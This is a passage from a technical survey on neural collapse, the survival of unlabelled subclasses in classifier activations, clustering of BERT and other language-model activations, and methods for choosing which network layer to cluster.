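NC1 also ignores any variation at right angles to the differences between class means. We can show this by adding a second unit to the example, with class means at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The subclasses differ only in the second unit, where they are centred at 5 and −5, and both units have the same noise of 0.02. The pseudoinverse of Σ_B is zero in the second direction, so only the noise in the first unit counts, and NC1 is 0.000002. This is lower than before, even though the subclasses are now 10 apart.

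Large networks have room for such differences. The means of five classes span at most four dimensions, while the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, which leaves at least 508 directions that don't affect NC1. Training may also preserve differences along these directions, because the gradient of the loss with respect to h is always a combination of the class weights. Once the weights line up with the class means, the loss doesn't directly push h in any direction at right angles to them.

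*BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that variation within a species survived extensive training in a model that learned to match photographs of organisms to text giving their biological classification. This variation lay in directions at right angles to the differences between species. Ordinary classifiers may behave differently because they learn from arbitrary labels, not from text with a built-in hierarchy.

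### Recovering ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether subclasses survive neural collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. The pairs followed the dataset's class order, so they were more or less arbitrary. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels, using nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In the main run, NC1 and NC2 behaved as Papyan and colleagues had described, with the activations gathering into five groups.

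Yang and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between last-layer activations, both within each original class and between every two classes, to see what remained inside the groups. If only the labels mattered, an aeroplane would be as close to a dog as to another aeroplane. If only the images mattered, aeroplanes would be close to each other but no closer to dogs than to ships.

Early in training, activations were already close together within each original class, and the two classes merged under one label moved together only later. At the end of training, when the network made no training errors, the activations for two aeroplanes were still closer on average than those for an aeroplane and a dog. When Yang and colleagues plotted each merged class with t-SNE, it separated into two clear clusters that matched the original classes.

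They also ran the opposite experiment, randomly splitting each of the ten original classes into two to make 20 labels. The activations again formed ten groups early on. By the end, the random halves had partly separated under the influence of the labels, but the original ten classes were still visible in the distances.

The most informative test measured how much of the original labelling could be recovered:

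1. Reduce the last-layer activations of the training images to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Within each merged class, run k-means with two clusters.
3. Treat the ten resulting clusters as labels, and train a linear classifier to predict them from the full activations.
4. Apply this classifier to the CIFAR-10 test images and compare its answers with the ten original classes, using whichever matching of clusters to classes scores best.

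The accuracy was over 93%, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. Splitting each pair at random would have given about 50%. T-SNE plots can exaggerate small gaps, but a linear classifier on the full activations also separated new images. The distinctions were therefore not an artefact of the plots or specific to the training images.

Yang and colleagues had the advantage of knowing that each merged class contained exactly two subclasses, which someone looking for unknown subconcepts would not know. They compared the result with networks trained on the original labels, not with an untrained network, so the test doesn't show how much of the separation came from training.

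Yang and colleagues extended training to 1,000 passes through the data to test whether the clusters would merge given more time. The first merged class still separated into aeroplanes and dogs. They conclude that the labels don't destroy this structure within a normal training budget, which leaves open what would happen with unlimited training.

### Similar subclasses and VGG

Aeroplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so Yang and colleagues tested more natural groupings by training a ResNet-18 on the 20 official broad classes of CIFAR-100. The subclasses separated only partly. In one class of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, and the other three subclasses were more distinct. When Yang and colleagues assigned the 100 subclasses to 20 groups at random, the subclasses separated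 much better, as in the shuffled BREEDS hierarchy.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated eight Gaussian clusters, merged them in pairs and trained a small network on the merged labels. They divided the average squared distance between the two subclasses of a pair by the average squared distance within a subclass. A ratio of 1 means no subclass structure, and the one-unit example above would score 51. The ratio rose as the original clusters moved apart and stayed low when the two clusters in a pair were too similar.

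In an earlier experiment, Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts*, also trained networks on the 20 official classes of CIFAR-100. They matched single neurons in the penultimate layer to subclasses, then assigned each test image to the subclass of the most active neuron in its class's group. Accuracy was 22.5%, only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. When they made the neurons in each group compete, so that only one could respond strongly at a time, accuracy rose to 44.0%.

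The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues looked for one neuron per subclass, so they would have missed a distinction spread over many neurons, which clustering whole vectors can find. They also used natural groups, for which Yang and colleagues found much weaker separation.

The clearest exception is the VGG architecture. On the merged CIFAR-10 labels, DenseNet gave similar results to ResNet, but VGG's activations showed no difference between the two classes in a pair, even early in training. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this. VGG networks can separate unlabelled subclasses in other settings, since Nguyen and Kornblith found high clusterability near the end of VGG-16 on shuffled classes. They used larger photographs and examined every layer, while Yang and colleagues looked only at the last layer.

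The VGG network's last layer probably never represented some subclasses separately. They don't separate even early in training, so late collapse can't have erased the distinction.

### Why training can create unlabelled clusters

Yang and colleagues also proved that a simple network can form separate clusters for two subclasses with the same label. Their data come from four clusters, whose means are at right angles to each other and all have length τ. Each example is its cluster's mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ in each of d dimensions. Clusters 1 and 2 are labeled +1, and clusters 3 and 4 are labeled −1. The network has one hidden layer with random starting weights, and its output is the sum of the hidden activations.

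The theorem states that, under certain conditions and with high probability, training by gradient descent gives

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₃)‖

for any training examples x₁ and x₂ from cluster 1 and x₃ from cluster 2. Here h(x) is the vector of hidden activations for x, and ≪ means "much smaller than". The two clusters share a label, but their examples end up much further from each other than from their own kind.

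The proof compares how quickly a neuron's weights align with a cluster's mean and with the noise in a single example. All the examples in a cluster share the same mean, so they all push the weights towards it. Their noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other in high dimensions, so only the example containing a given noise vector pushes the weights towards it. With n examples in total, alignment with the mean grows roughly nτ²/(4κ²d) times as fast as alignment with one example's noise. The hidden activations therefore come to depend mostly on the cluster and hardly at all on the noise.

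That explains why examples from one cluster end up close together. The two clusters stay apart because of the random starting weights, which happen to make some neurons respond more strongly to the mean of cluster 1 and others to the mean of cluster 2. Stronger responses grow faster, so training amplifies these initial differences. The neurons can specialise in this way even though the label doesn't require it.

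For the paper's example settings, the proof's explicit conditions hold only when d exceeds roughly 10⁹⁰, far larger than in any real classifier. The proof also covers only the part of training in which the neurons' responses are still small. The theorem therefore helps explain why unlabelled clusters appear early, but it doesn't show that they survive the terminal phase.

### Does collapse extend to new images?

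Papyan and colleagues measured NC1 on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that collapse is less complete on new images. If it were equally complete, a classifier trained on broad labels would be useless for finding subclasses in new images. The paper defines a strong form of collapse on new data, in which every input lands on the point for its correct class, and a weak form, in which every input lands on one of the class points, but possibly the wrong one.

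The strong form is implausible because it has to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify new ones as well as the best possible classifier. The weak form is possible in principle, but it would severely limit what the activations could be used for. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, and every new image's activations land on one of two points. A classifier using those activations could give only two different answers, so its accuracy on the ten original classes could be at most 20%.

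By the same reasoning, a network with five collapsed points can score at most 50%. Yang and colleagues' score of over 93% is strong evidence that their ResNet-18 had not fully collapsed on test images.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They divided the average squared distance from activations to their class mean by the average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean. Unlike NC1, this ratio counts variation in every direction, so it would be 0.25 in the two-unit example above. The ratio usually, but not always, fell close to zero on training images, and it never became negligible on test images.

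Their VGG networks kept a noticeable spread even on the CIFAR-10 training images. But the VGG network of Yang and colleagues showed no subclass structure on the same images, so the leftover spread is evidently useful only if it is arranged by subclass.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) take the opposing view in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reporting that collapse extends to new images of the training classes and even to new classes. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Hui and colleagues count it as collapse only if the spread vanishes with enough training on a fixed number of images, and they argue that Galanti and colleagues' results don't meet this standard. More training data does reduce the spread. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between the within-class variance of the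 training data and that of the whole population is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. With 100 times as many examples, this limit is ten times smaller.

I think Hui and colleagues are right about what matters for clustering. A small but nonzero spread can still contain clear subclasses, as in the one-unit example, so a shrinking test spread doesn't show that the subclasses disappear.

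The results on new classes are also less relevant to broad labels than they may seem. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, explains that the theory guarantees good performance on new classes when the network has learned from many classes with many examples each. A network trained on the labels "animal" and "object" has learned from only two classes.

Hui and colleagues tested that situation. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish four kinds of object from four kinds of animal, saved it at different stages, and then retrained each saved version on all eight classes. Versions with more complete collapse on the training images ended up less accurate. The same happened with handwritten digits after training to tell odd from even. They retrained the whole network because a linear classifier on the fixed activations did much worse. That didn't happen in Yang and colleagues' test, probably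 because cats and horses are harder to keep apart under one label than aeroplanes and dogs.

These results are a reason to cluster held-out images, whose activations have probably collapsed less. But some of the extra spread may come from classification errors rather than subclasses.

### Many classifiers never collapse

In practice, networks reach the terminal phase less often than the theory might suggest. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't enforce neural collapse, even though it is the theoretical optimum. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and for the language model BERT on two text datasets. NC1 didn't approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training.

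GEORGE used the first two of these datasets, and many of its clusters on them were poor. Collapse is therefore unlikely to explain those clusters, at least with ordinary amounts of training. The networks may instead have represented the subclasses weakly, or along directions that contributed little to the distances between activations.

### Longer training and coarser labels

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) suggests that the structure Yang and colleagues found is temporary. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language with eight labels, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes. The loss treated "red circle" and "red square" as no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star", but early in training the activations still reflected the shared colours and shapes. In the larger models, this pattern later weakened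 and the eight labels moved towards equal distances from one another.

Zhao and colleagues see this as an answer to the earlier image experiments. In their view, input structure appears first, and collapse follows given enough capacity and time. But they mainly measure similarity between labels, while Yang and colleagues studied subclasses within one label. A closer parallel would test whether dark red and light red circles, which share a label, stay separate.

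The amounts of training are also hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes through 800 examples, or 8 million examples counting repeats. In their long run, Yang and colleagues trained for only 1,000 passes, but through 50,000 images, or 50 million on the same count.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) gives more direct evidence of subclasses disappearing, though under a different loss. It studied supervised contrastive learning, which explicitly pulls together the activations of inputs with the same label. Gradient descent learned subclass features early in training and later unlearned them. Some solutions that minimise the loss keep the subclasses apart, but the simplest ones collapse them. The paper conjectures that the collapse happens because gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. Ordinary classifiers might also lose subclasses,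 but more slowly, although the 1,000-pass run gives no sign of it.

Much can survive even very coarse training. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) divided the ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 classes and trained hundreds of networks on them. As expected, training on four classes pulled those classes apart in the activations. They then compared distances between activations with human judgements of similarity among 1,854 kinds of object. Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with people better than the same design trained on 1,000 classes, and the best of the coarsely trained networks also agreed with people better than CLIP did.

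If those networks had represented only the eight labels, all the objects within a class would have been equally similar, which makes such close agreement with people unlikely. However, much of the agreement could come from broad distinctions, such as living versus non-living, so it doesn't show that similar subclasses form separate clusters. Mehta and Bonner also used the layer that agreed best with people, which may not be the last one. In most of their experiments, they derived the classes from the features of an existing network, but hand-made classes gave similar results.

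*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) looked at correlations between units instead of distances between activation vectors. During the terminal phase, these correlation patterns became more variable within each class while NC1 fell. So the activations may still vary in a structured way as they shrink towards their class means, but the result doesn't show that this structure corresponds to subclasses.

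### When deep layers show only the labels

When all classes are clustered together, deep layers often do show only the labels in practice. In the last layer of a well-trained classifier, the gaps between labels can be so large that k-means and silhouette scores recover little else. Within a single broad class, this is exactly true only after complete collapse, which the evidence suggests is rare on new images. It is nearly true for subclasses as alike as bicycles and motorcycles, and for the VGG network on merged CIFAR-10 classes, but clearly false for the ResNet that kept aeroplanes and dogs apart.

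When two subclasses are mixed in the last layer, the network may have learned the distinction and then collapsed it, or may never have learned it. Copies of the network saved earlier in training can help show which happened. If bicycles and motorcycles were separate after 20 passes through the data and mixed after 350, collapse is the likely cause.

An earlier layer of the finished network can serve the same purpose. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the last layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. They describe this result as preliminary, but it fits the common advice to look a little further from the output. CRAFT, a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, follows this advice by going back to earlier layers when concepts seem to have merged.

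## The same problem in language models

Clustering a language model's activations usually means clustering words in context. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer outputs one activation vector per token. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so each occurrence of a word has its own vector. Researchers can treat all the occurrences of one word as the broad class and the word's senses as subclasses. They also cluster many words together, which can produce groups such as adjectives or names of football players.

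Pretraining doesn't use class labels. BERT learns to fill in words hidden from a sentence, using the text on both sides. GPT-2 and Llama learn to predict the next token from the text before it. The closest thing to a label is the missing or next token, which can be any of tens of thousands. Because the model computes its predictions from the last layer, activations there tend to reflect which token is likely to appear. If neural collapse occurred, it would pull together contexts with the same next token, whatever their topic. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task such as judging whether a review is positive, uses class labels again.

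### "Mouse" at three layers

Before the first full layer, an embedding layer converts each token into a starting vector. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that every occurrence of a word has the same vector there, apart from any information about its position. "Current" starts out the same in texts about electricity, bank accounts and oceans, so any later separation must come from the context. Photographs lack this shared starting point because their pixels already differ.

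The table uses invented numbers to show how clusters for the word "mouse" might change with depth. In each pair, the first number represents the word's sense and the second represents the likely next token.

| Text so far | Sense | Likely next token | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat caught a mouse | animal | full stop | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Both the cat and the mouse | animal | "were" | (3, −1) | (1, −4) |
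| She plugged in a mouse | device | full stop | (−3, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Both the keyboard and the mouse | device | "were" | (−3, −1) | (−1, −4) |

At the embedding layer, all four occurrences are at the same point, so clustering can't separate them. At the middle layer, dividing them by sense leaves a total squared distance of 4 from the cluster centres, compared with 36 for dividing them by next token, so k-means with two clusters finds the senses. At the final layer, the total is 64 for sense and 4 for next token, so k-means groups the occurrences by next token instead. A linear probe could still read the sense from the first number in each activation.

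Real models show something similar. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared pairs of sentences that use the same word in two senses. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on about 160 words with unrelated senses, such as "bank", and about 90 with a newer sense, such as "mouse". The cosine distance between the two activation vectors, which depends only on their directions, was greatest in the middle layers and partly shrank in the late ones. Yet the models' next-token predictions differed most in the final layers. Copying a late activation from one sentence into the other also changed the output, so the late activations still differed in a way that affected it.

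Vectors can become more similar in direction while the difference between them stays the same. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.4. If their shared first component grows from 2 to 20, the cosine distance falls to 0.005, but the straight-line distance is still 2. Subtracting the average vector before normalising would remove the shared component.

However, a difference in context isn't always a difference in sense. Scott and colleagues use the example sentence "The bank of the river was muddy". These models read from left to right, so the only word before "bank" is "The", and the activation at "bank" can't reflect the river. When a pair includes a sentence like this, some of the distance between the two activations must come from other differences in the preceding text.

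The middle layers don't always separate senses best. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a cosine-based score for which lower values mean stronger separation:

| Model | Embedding or first listed layer | Middle layer | Last listed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.735 | 0.423 | 0.290 |
| BERT | 0.662 | 0.367 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 0.250 | 0.542 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.911 | 0.476 | 0.261 |

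ELECTRA, which is trained to spot replaced words, fits the pattern of a peak in the middle layers. GPT-2 does not, although Scott and colleagues found that pattern in its smallest version. LLaMA-2-13B separates senses about equally well at layer 10 (0.262) and at the end, but less well in between.

Splitting "mouse" is also easier than the practical task because we already know that it has two senses. K-means with two clusters would split "Tuesday" too, although it has only one. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested clustering on text with a realistic mix of words, many of which had only one sense. No unsupervised method beat leaving all the occurrences of each word in one cluster.

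### Concepts in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) published the founding study of this kind, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They recorded activations for 250,000 sentences from news articles at BERT's embedding layer and each of its 12 layers. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then used Ward's method to form 1,000 clusters at each layer. They chose this number to avoid very large and very small clusters, because the elbow and silhouette methods gave unreliable results.

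Ward's method needed about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors, so the researchers reduced 5 million word occurrences to about 210,000. They dropped grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times. This probably removed most everyday words with several senses, so the study is more informative about groups of different words than about senses of the same word.

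Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful and used 174 different labels, 152 of which were semantic. Some clusters were finer than standard linguistic categories. For example, decimal numbers formed separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, which were neighbours in the tree of merges. Animals separated into land, sea and flying groups. Another cluster put "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", even where nothing in the sentence indicated anyone's sex.

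The 87.1% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. The annotators could accept any shared linguistic property, including the same word ending, and Dalvi and colleagues didn't report how many clusters from an untrained network would pass.

Annotating every layer by hand would have been expensive, so they compared layers using automatic labels. A cluster matched a label if at least 90% of its words had it. Clusters could match more than one label:

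| Kind of label | Final-layer clusters matched | Where matches were most common |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strings of letters | 2.0% | Embedding layer |
| Capitalisation | 23% | Higher layers |
| Part of speech | 30% | Middle and higher layers |
| Semantic tag | 10% | Middle and higher layers |
| Type of phrase | 6.3% | Middle and higher layers |
| WordNet category | 3.9% | Embedding and lower layers |
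| First word of a sentence | 3.5% | Last layers |

Dalvi and colleagues summarise the trend as a move from shallow lexical groups to semantic relations, but the results for meaning are mixed. WordNet categories, which group words by meaning, matched best in the lower layers, perhaps because the researchers looked them up in a dictionary without using the context. Shallow layers represent each word in much the same way wherever it appears, so their clusters suit labels that also ignore context. The part-of-speech labels came from a tagger based on BERT, which might favour groups that BERT forms.

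### Fine-tuning brings labels back

*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to BERT and two related models, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, before and after fine-tuning. It used 600 clusters per layer and required 95% agreement for a match.

Fine-tuning changed the upper layers most. In the original BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. That share fell below 5% in the final layers after fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, and rose above 80% after fine-tuning on parts of speech. The lower layers kept more of their original clusters, but even at the embedding layer, only about half of the clusters matched between the original BERT and the one trained on sentiment. Some of the mismatch may come from unstable clustering rather than fine-tuning.

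The researchers also looked for clusters in which at least 95% of the words came from reviews with the same sentiment. The original models had none, but the last layers of the fine-tuned models had many. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if half of all words came from positive reviews, a random group of 20 words would have at least 95% from positive reviews about once in 50,000 tries. In ALBERT, which uses the same weights at every layer, these clusters appeared from layer 3 onwards.

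But Durrani and colleagues found no clusters dominated by a label in models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that single words reveal less about the answer in this task because it depends on how the two sentences relate.

They then added words from the most one-sided clusters to the start of new sentences. In BERT, this reversed the predicted sentiment 41–45% of the time. In ALBERT, words from toxic clusters made the model classify harmless sentences as hate speech up to 91.5% of the time, but words from non-toxic clusters never made it classify hate speech as harmless. These results show that the words influence the output. Comparing them with strongly positive and negative words from a dictionary would help show whether the clusters identify especially influential words.

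### K-means against Ward's method

The memory needed for Ward's method limits how much text researchers can study. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared it with k-means and the Leaders algorithm. The Leaders algorithm first merges nearby points, then applies Ward's method to their averages. They fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech and formed 600 clusters from its last layer. They measured alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag, and coverage, the share of tags that match at least one cluster.

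| Algorithm | Word occurrences | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward's method | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

K-means did at least as well on the same data, and better still on the full set. It needed less than 14 GB of memory for 906,000 occurrences, while Ward's method needed 450 GB for 245,000. K-means also took about nine hours instead of fourteen. On a more complex set of grammatical tags, the Leaders algorithm did slightly better in two of the three layers tested.

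Fine-tuning had already organised the last layer around the tags, so the test mainly measures how well each algorithm recovers known labels. The case for k-means is weaker when the goal is to find unlabelled distinctions within a tag, since the two methods did about equally well on Nguyen and Kornblith's unlabelled image subclasses.

Hawasly and colleagues also applied k-means to Llama-2-7B without fine-tuning it. At layer 20 of 32, alignment was 27.5% and coverage 55.6%. Leaving out words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times halved the data, and alignment fell to 22.2% and coverage to 28.9%. They conclude that more data reveals more structure. But the filter also removes very common words such as "the" and "of", and some parts of speech may have had too few words left to form a cluster.

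*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) proposes a different way to handle large datasets. The method trains a fixed number of reference vectors, called a codebook, assigns each activation to one of them, and treats the words that share a reference vector as a concept.

### Which layers are most useful

Most recent comparisons of layers use whole texts instead of single words, often averaging each text's token vectors. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (*Layer by Layer*, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking texts by relevance. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

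To explain this, they measured how widely the token vectors of a text spread across different directions:

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. S is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and log 10, or about 2.3, if they spread evenly over ten directions. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, S dipped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard noise while keeping the important information, and that the last layer is too specialised in predicting tokens.

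They consider autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each item from the ones before it, the main cause. An image model trained this way also did best in its middle layers, while four other vision transformers kept improving through the last layer. But intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT, which isn't autoregressive, so this can't be the whole explanation. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores also makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

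A newer study found smaller gains from changing only the layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each layer of these models contains several components, or modules, and adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Reading the residual stream 60% of the way through the model instead of at the end changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. At the same depth, reading the output of the layer's second normalisation step improved accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Studies that report only a layer number therefore omit where in the layer the activations were read, which can affect accuracy more than the choice of layer.

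The difference from the earlier results may come partly from the tasks, because clustering and ranking by similarity depend on distances more directly than probes do. Moving to a middle layer could therefore help clustering more than it helps a probe, but Odonnat and colleagues didn't test clustering.

In other 2026 studies, the best layer came later. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance rose, dipped in the middle layers and recovered near the end, usually peaking in one of the last few layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) found that the penultimate layer was the best or close to it when a prompt was used to extract a vector for a text. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which studied video and multimodal models, found no single best depth, but two models trained to produce vectors for comparing inputs did best at or near their last layer. The last layer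 seems least suitable when the model's training task differs most from what the experimenter wants to measure.

### Clustering a larger model

An informal experiment from 2026 used k-means to cluster nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken from 50,000 documents. The experiment first subtracted the average vector from each activation and scaled the result to length 1. K-means then formed 64 clusters from a sample of a million activations, and five rounds of splitting every cluster in two produced 2,048 clusters.

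Some of the splits were easy to interpret. A cluster of nouns divided into physical and abstract things, and the physical things then divided into objects and spaces. Different uses of "in" formed separate clusters, including "in" after a verb, at the start of a sentence and in medical texts. Other splits made little sense, such as one that put "is", "was" and "are" on both sides.

To test whether the clusters were coherent, another language model was shown two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token highlighted in each snippet. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored about 79% on the same test with features from a sparse autoencoder.

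This comparison favours the clusters. Each set contained the 20 best examples, chosen from about 161,000 per cluster at the first level but only about 39 per autoencoder feature. The autoencoder sets therefore included much weaker examples. Simple groups also score well on this test, because 20 snippets that all highlight "in" are easy to recognise. Clustering the embedding layer might score just as well, but the experiment didn't include that control.

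A second test replaced the last token's activation with one in the direction of a cluster's centre. When the cluster was for "org" in Java code, the model continued text ending in "import java" as if it had ended in "org". When the cluster was for full stops, the model continued an unfinished sentence with a capital letter. These examples show that a cluster's average activation can affect the output. They don't show that the cluster's boundary affects how the model works, since the average of any large set of "org" activations might have the same effect.

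## Ways of choosing a layer

Anyone who clusters activations has to choose at least one layer, and researchers have no standard way of doing it. The main approaches need different information and make different assumptions:

| Approach | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the penultimate layer | Nothing extra | The final features still contain the distinctions |
| Compare layers on known subclasses | Subclass labels for some inputs | Unknown subconcepts separate at similar layers to known subclasses |
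| Compare layers with a label-free score | Activations from each layer, sometimes from several trained networks | The score is higher where clusters match real subconcepts |
| Use several layers | A way to weight or link them | Different distinctions appear at different depths |

Always using the penultimate layer prevents an experimenter from trying ten layers and reporting the one with the most appealing clusters. It also makes studies easier to compare. But the best layer can be earlier, as in VGG-16, and running k-means on the penultimate layer doesn't reveal this.

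### Using a labelled sample

An experimenter can compare layers by labeling only a small part of the data. For example, they could cluster 5,000 photographs of dogs at each layer, label the breeds of 200, and calculate AMI on those 200.

This works only if the unlabelled distinctions separate at about the same depth as the labelled ones. In ResNet-152, Doimo and colleagues compared density peaks with two sets of labels, one dividing the images into animals and artefacts and the other into 300 classes:

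| Layer | ARI with animals and artefacts | ARI with 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.22 | about 0 |
| Near the output | about 0 | 0.55 |

For two equal groups, an ARI of 0.22 means that about 73% of the images are in the right group. The clusters match the broad labels best at layer 142 and the fine labels best at the end of the network. At layer 145, between the two, one peak contained Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows.

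Near the output, the animal peaks were still mostly on one side and the artefact peaks on the other, even though the ARI was 0. The two large peaks had broken into many small ones, which lowers the ARI. Merging nearby peaks could recover much of the broad division, so an experimenter should try several numbers of clusters at a layer before rejecting it.

Comparing many layers also inflates the best score. If 20 layers are equally good and each AMI has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest will be about 0.06 too high on average. Scoring the chosen layer again on labelled images that were not used to choose it removes this bias.

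### Why silhouettes at different layers are hard to compare

The silhouette coefficient needs no labels, so it may seem a natural way to compare layers. But its value depends on the number of dimensions as well as on the clusters. Suppose the centres of two dog breeds are 4 units apart in one direction, and the activations have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The table gives approximate distances and silhouettes for the correct division into breeds:

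| Units in the layer | Distance within a breed | Distance between breeds | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 44.9 | 0.004 |

A boundary halfway between the centres would misplace 2.3% of the dogs at either layer, yet one silhouette is about 60 times the other.

Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, study methods that learn a new set of features along with the clusters, so each result has its own feature space. Researchers often score each result in its own space and pick the one with the highest score. Wang and Ye prove that this can fail even if the score ranks results perfectly within each space. Scores may be higher in one space than in another, and this difference can outweigh the difference in quality between the clusterings. The same reasoning applies to choosing a layer, since each layer has its own feature space.

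GEORGE's results on CelebA are a real example, since BiT's features gave better clusters than the classifier's own activations but a lower silhouette.

Wang and Ye suggest scoring every clustering in every space. With three layers, this means scoring each layer's clusters using the distances at all three, which gives nine scores. Their method then identifies spaces where the clusterings rank similarly and combines the scores from those spaces. In their experiments, the results agreed better with true labels than those from the usual practice did.

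But spaces can also agree because they share a mistake. If two spaces each rank pairs of clusterings correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on 68% of pairs. Two spaces that are each right only 20% of the time will also agree on 68%. Layers of one network are especially likely to share mistakes, for instance if brightness affects the distances in every layer.

### Agreement between training runs

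Another label-free score is the agreement between clusters from networks trained with different random starting weights, but agreement can be high just because the images differ in colour or contrast.

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has breed labels for a sample of dogs, two trained networks and an untrained copy:

| Layer | AMI with breeds | AMI in the untrained copy | ARI between runs |
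|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Choosing by stability alone would lead to the early layer, where the clusters are almost unrelated to breed and training has barely improved them. The middle layer is best for finding breeds. It has the highest AMI, most of that AMI comes from training, and the two runs produce fairly similar clusters.

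Combining the two scores into one number would be arbitrary, because the result depends on how they are weighted. The plain average of AMI and ARI is 0.40 for the middle layer and 0.34 for the early one. If stability (ARI) counts twice as much, the averages become 0.42 and 0.43, so the early layer scores higher. It is safer to use stability to rule out layers and AMI to choose among the rest.

The late layer's instability is a serious problem for a claim about networks of this design in general, but it matters less for an audit of one network. The more relevant check for an audit is to cluster random subsets of the images using that network and see whether images that appear in two subsets are grouped the same way in both.

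### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them without losing much information. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if it winds through a 1,000-dimensional space. A common estimator called TwoNN uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant around each point, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the probability density

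p(μ) = d μ^−(d+1)

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The value of d that best fits the ratios of N points is

d = N / Σᵢ log μᵢ

If the second neighbour is typically 65% further away than the first, d is about 2. If it is only 5% further away, d is about 20.

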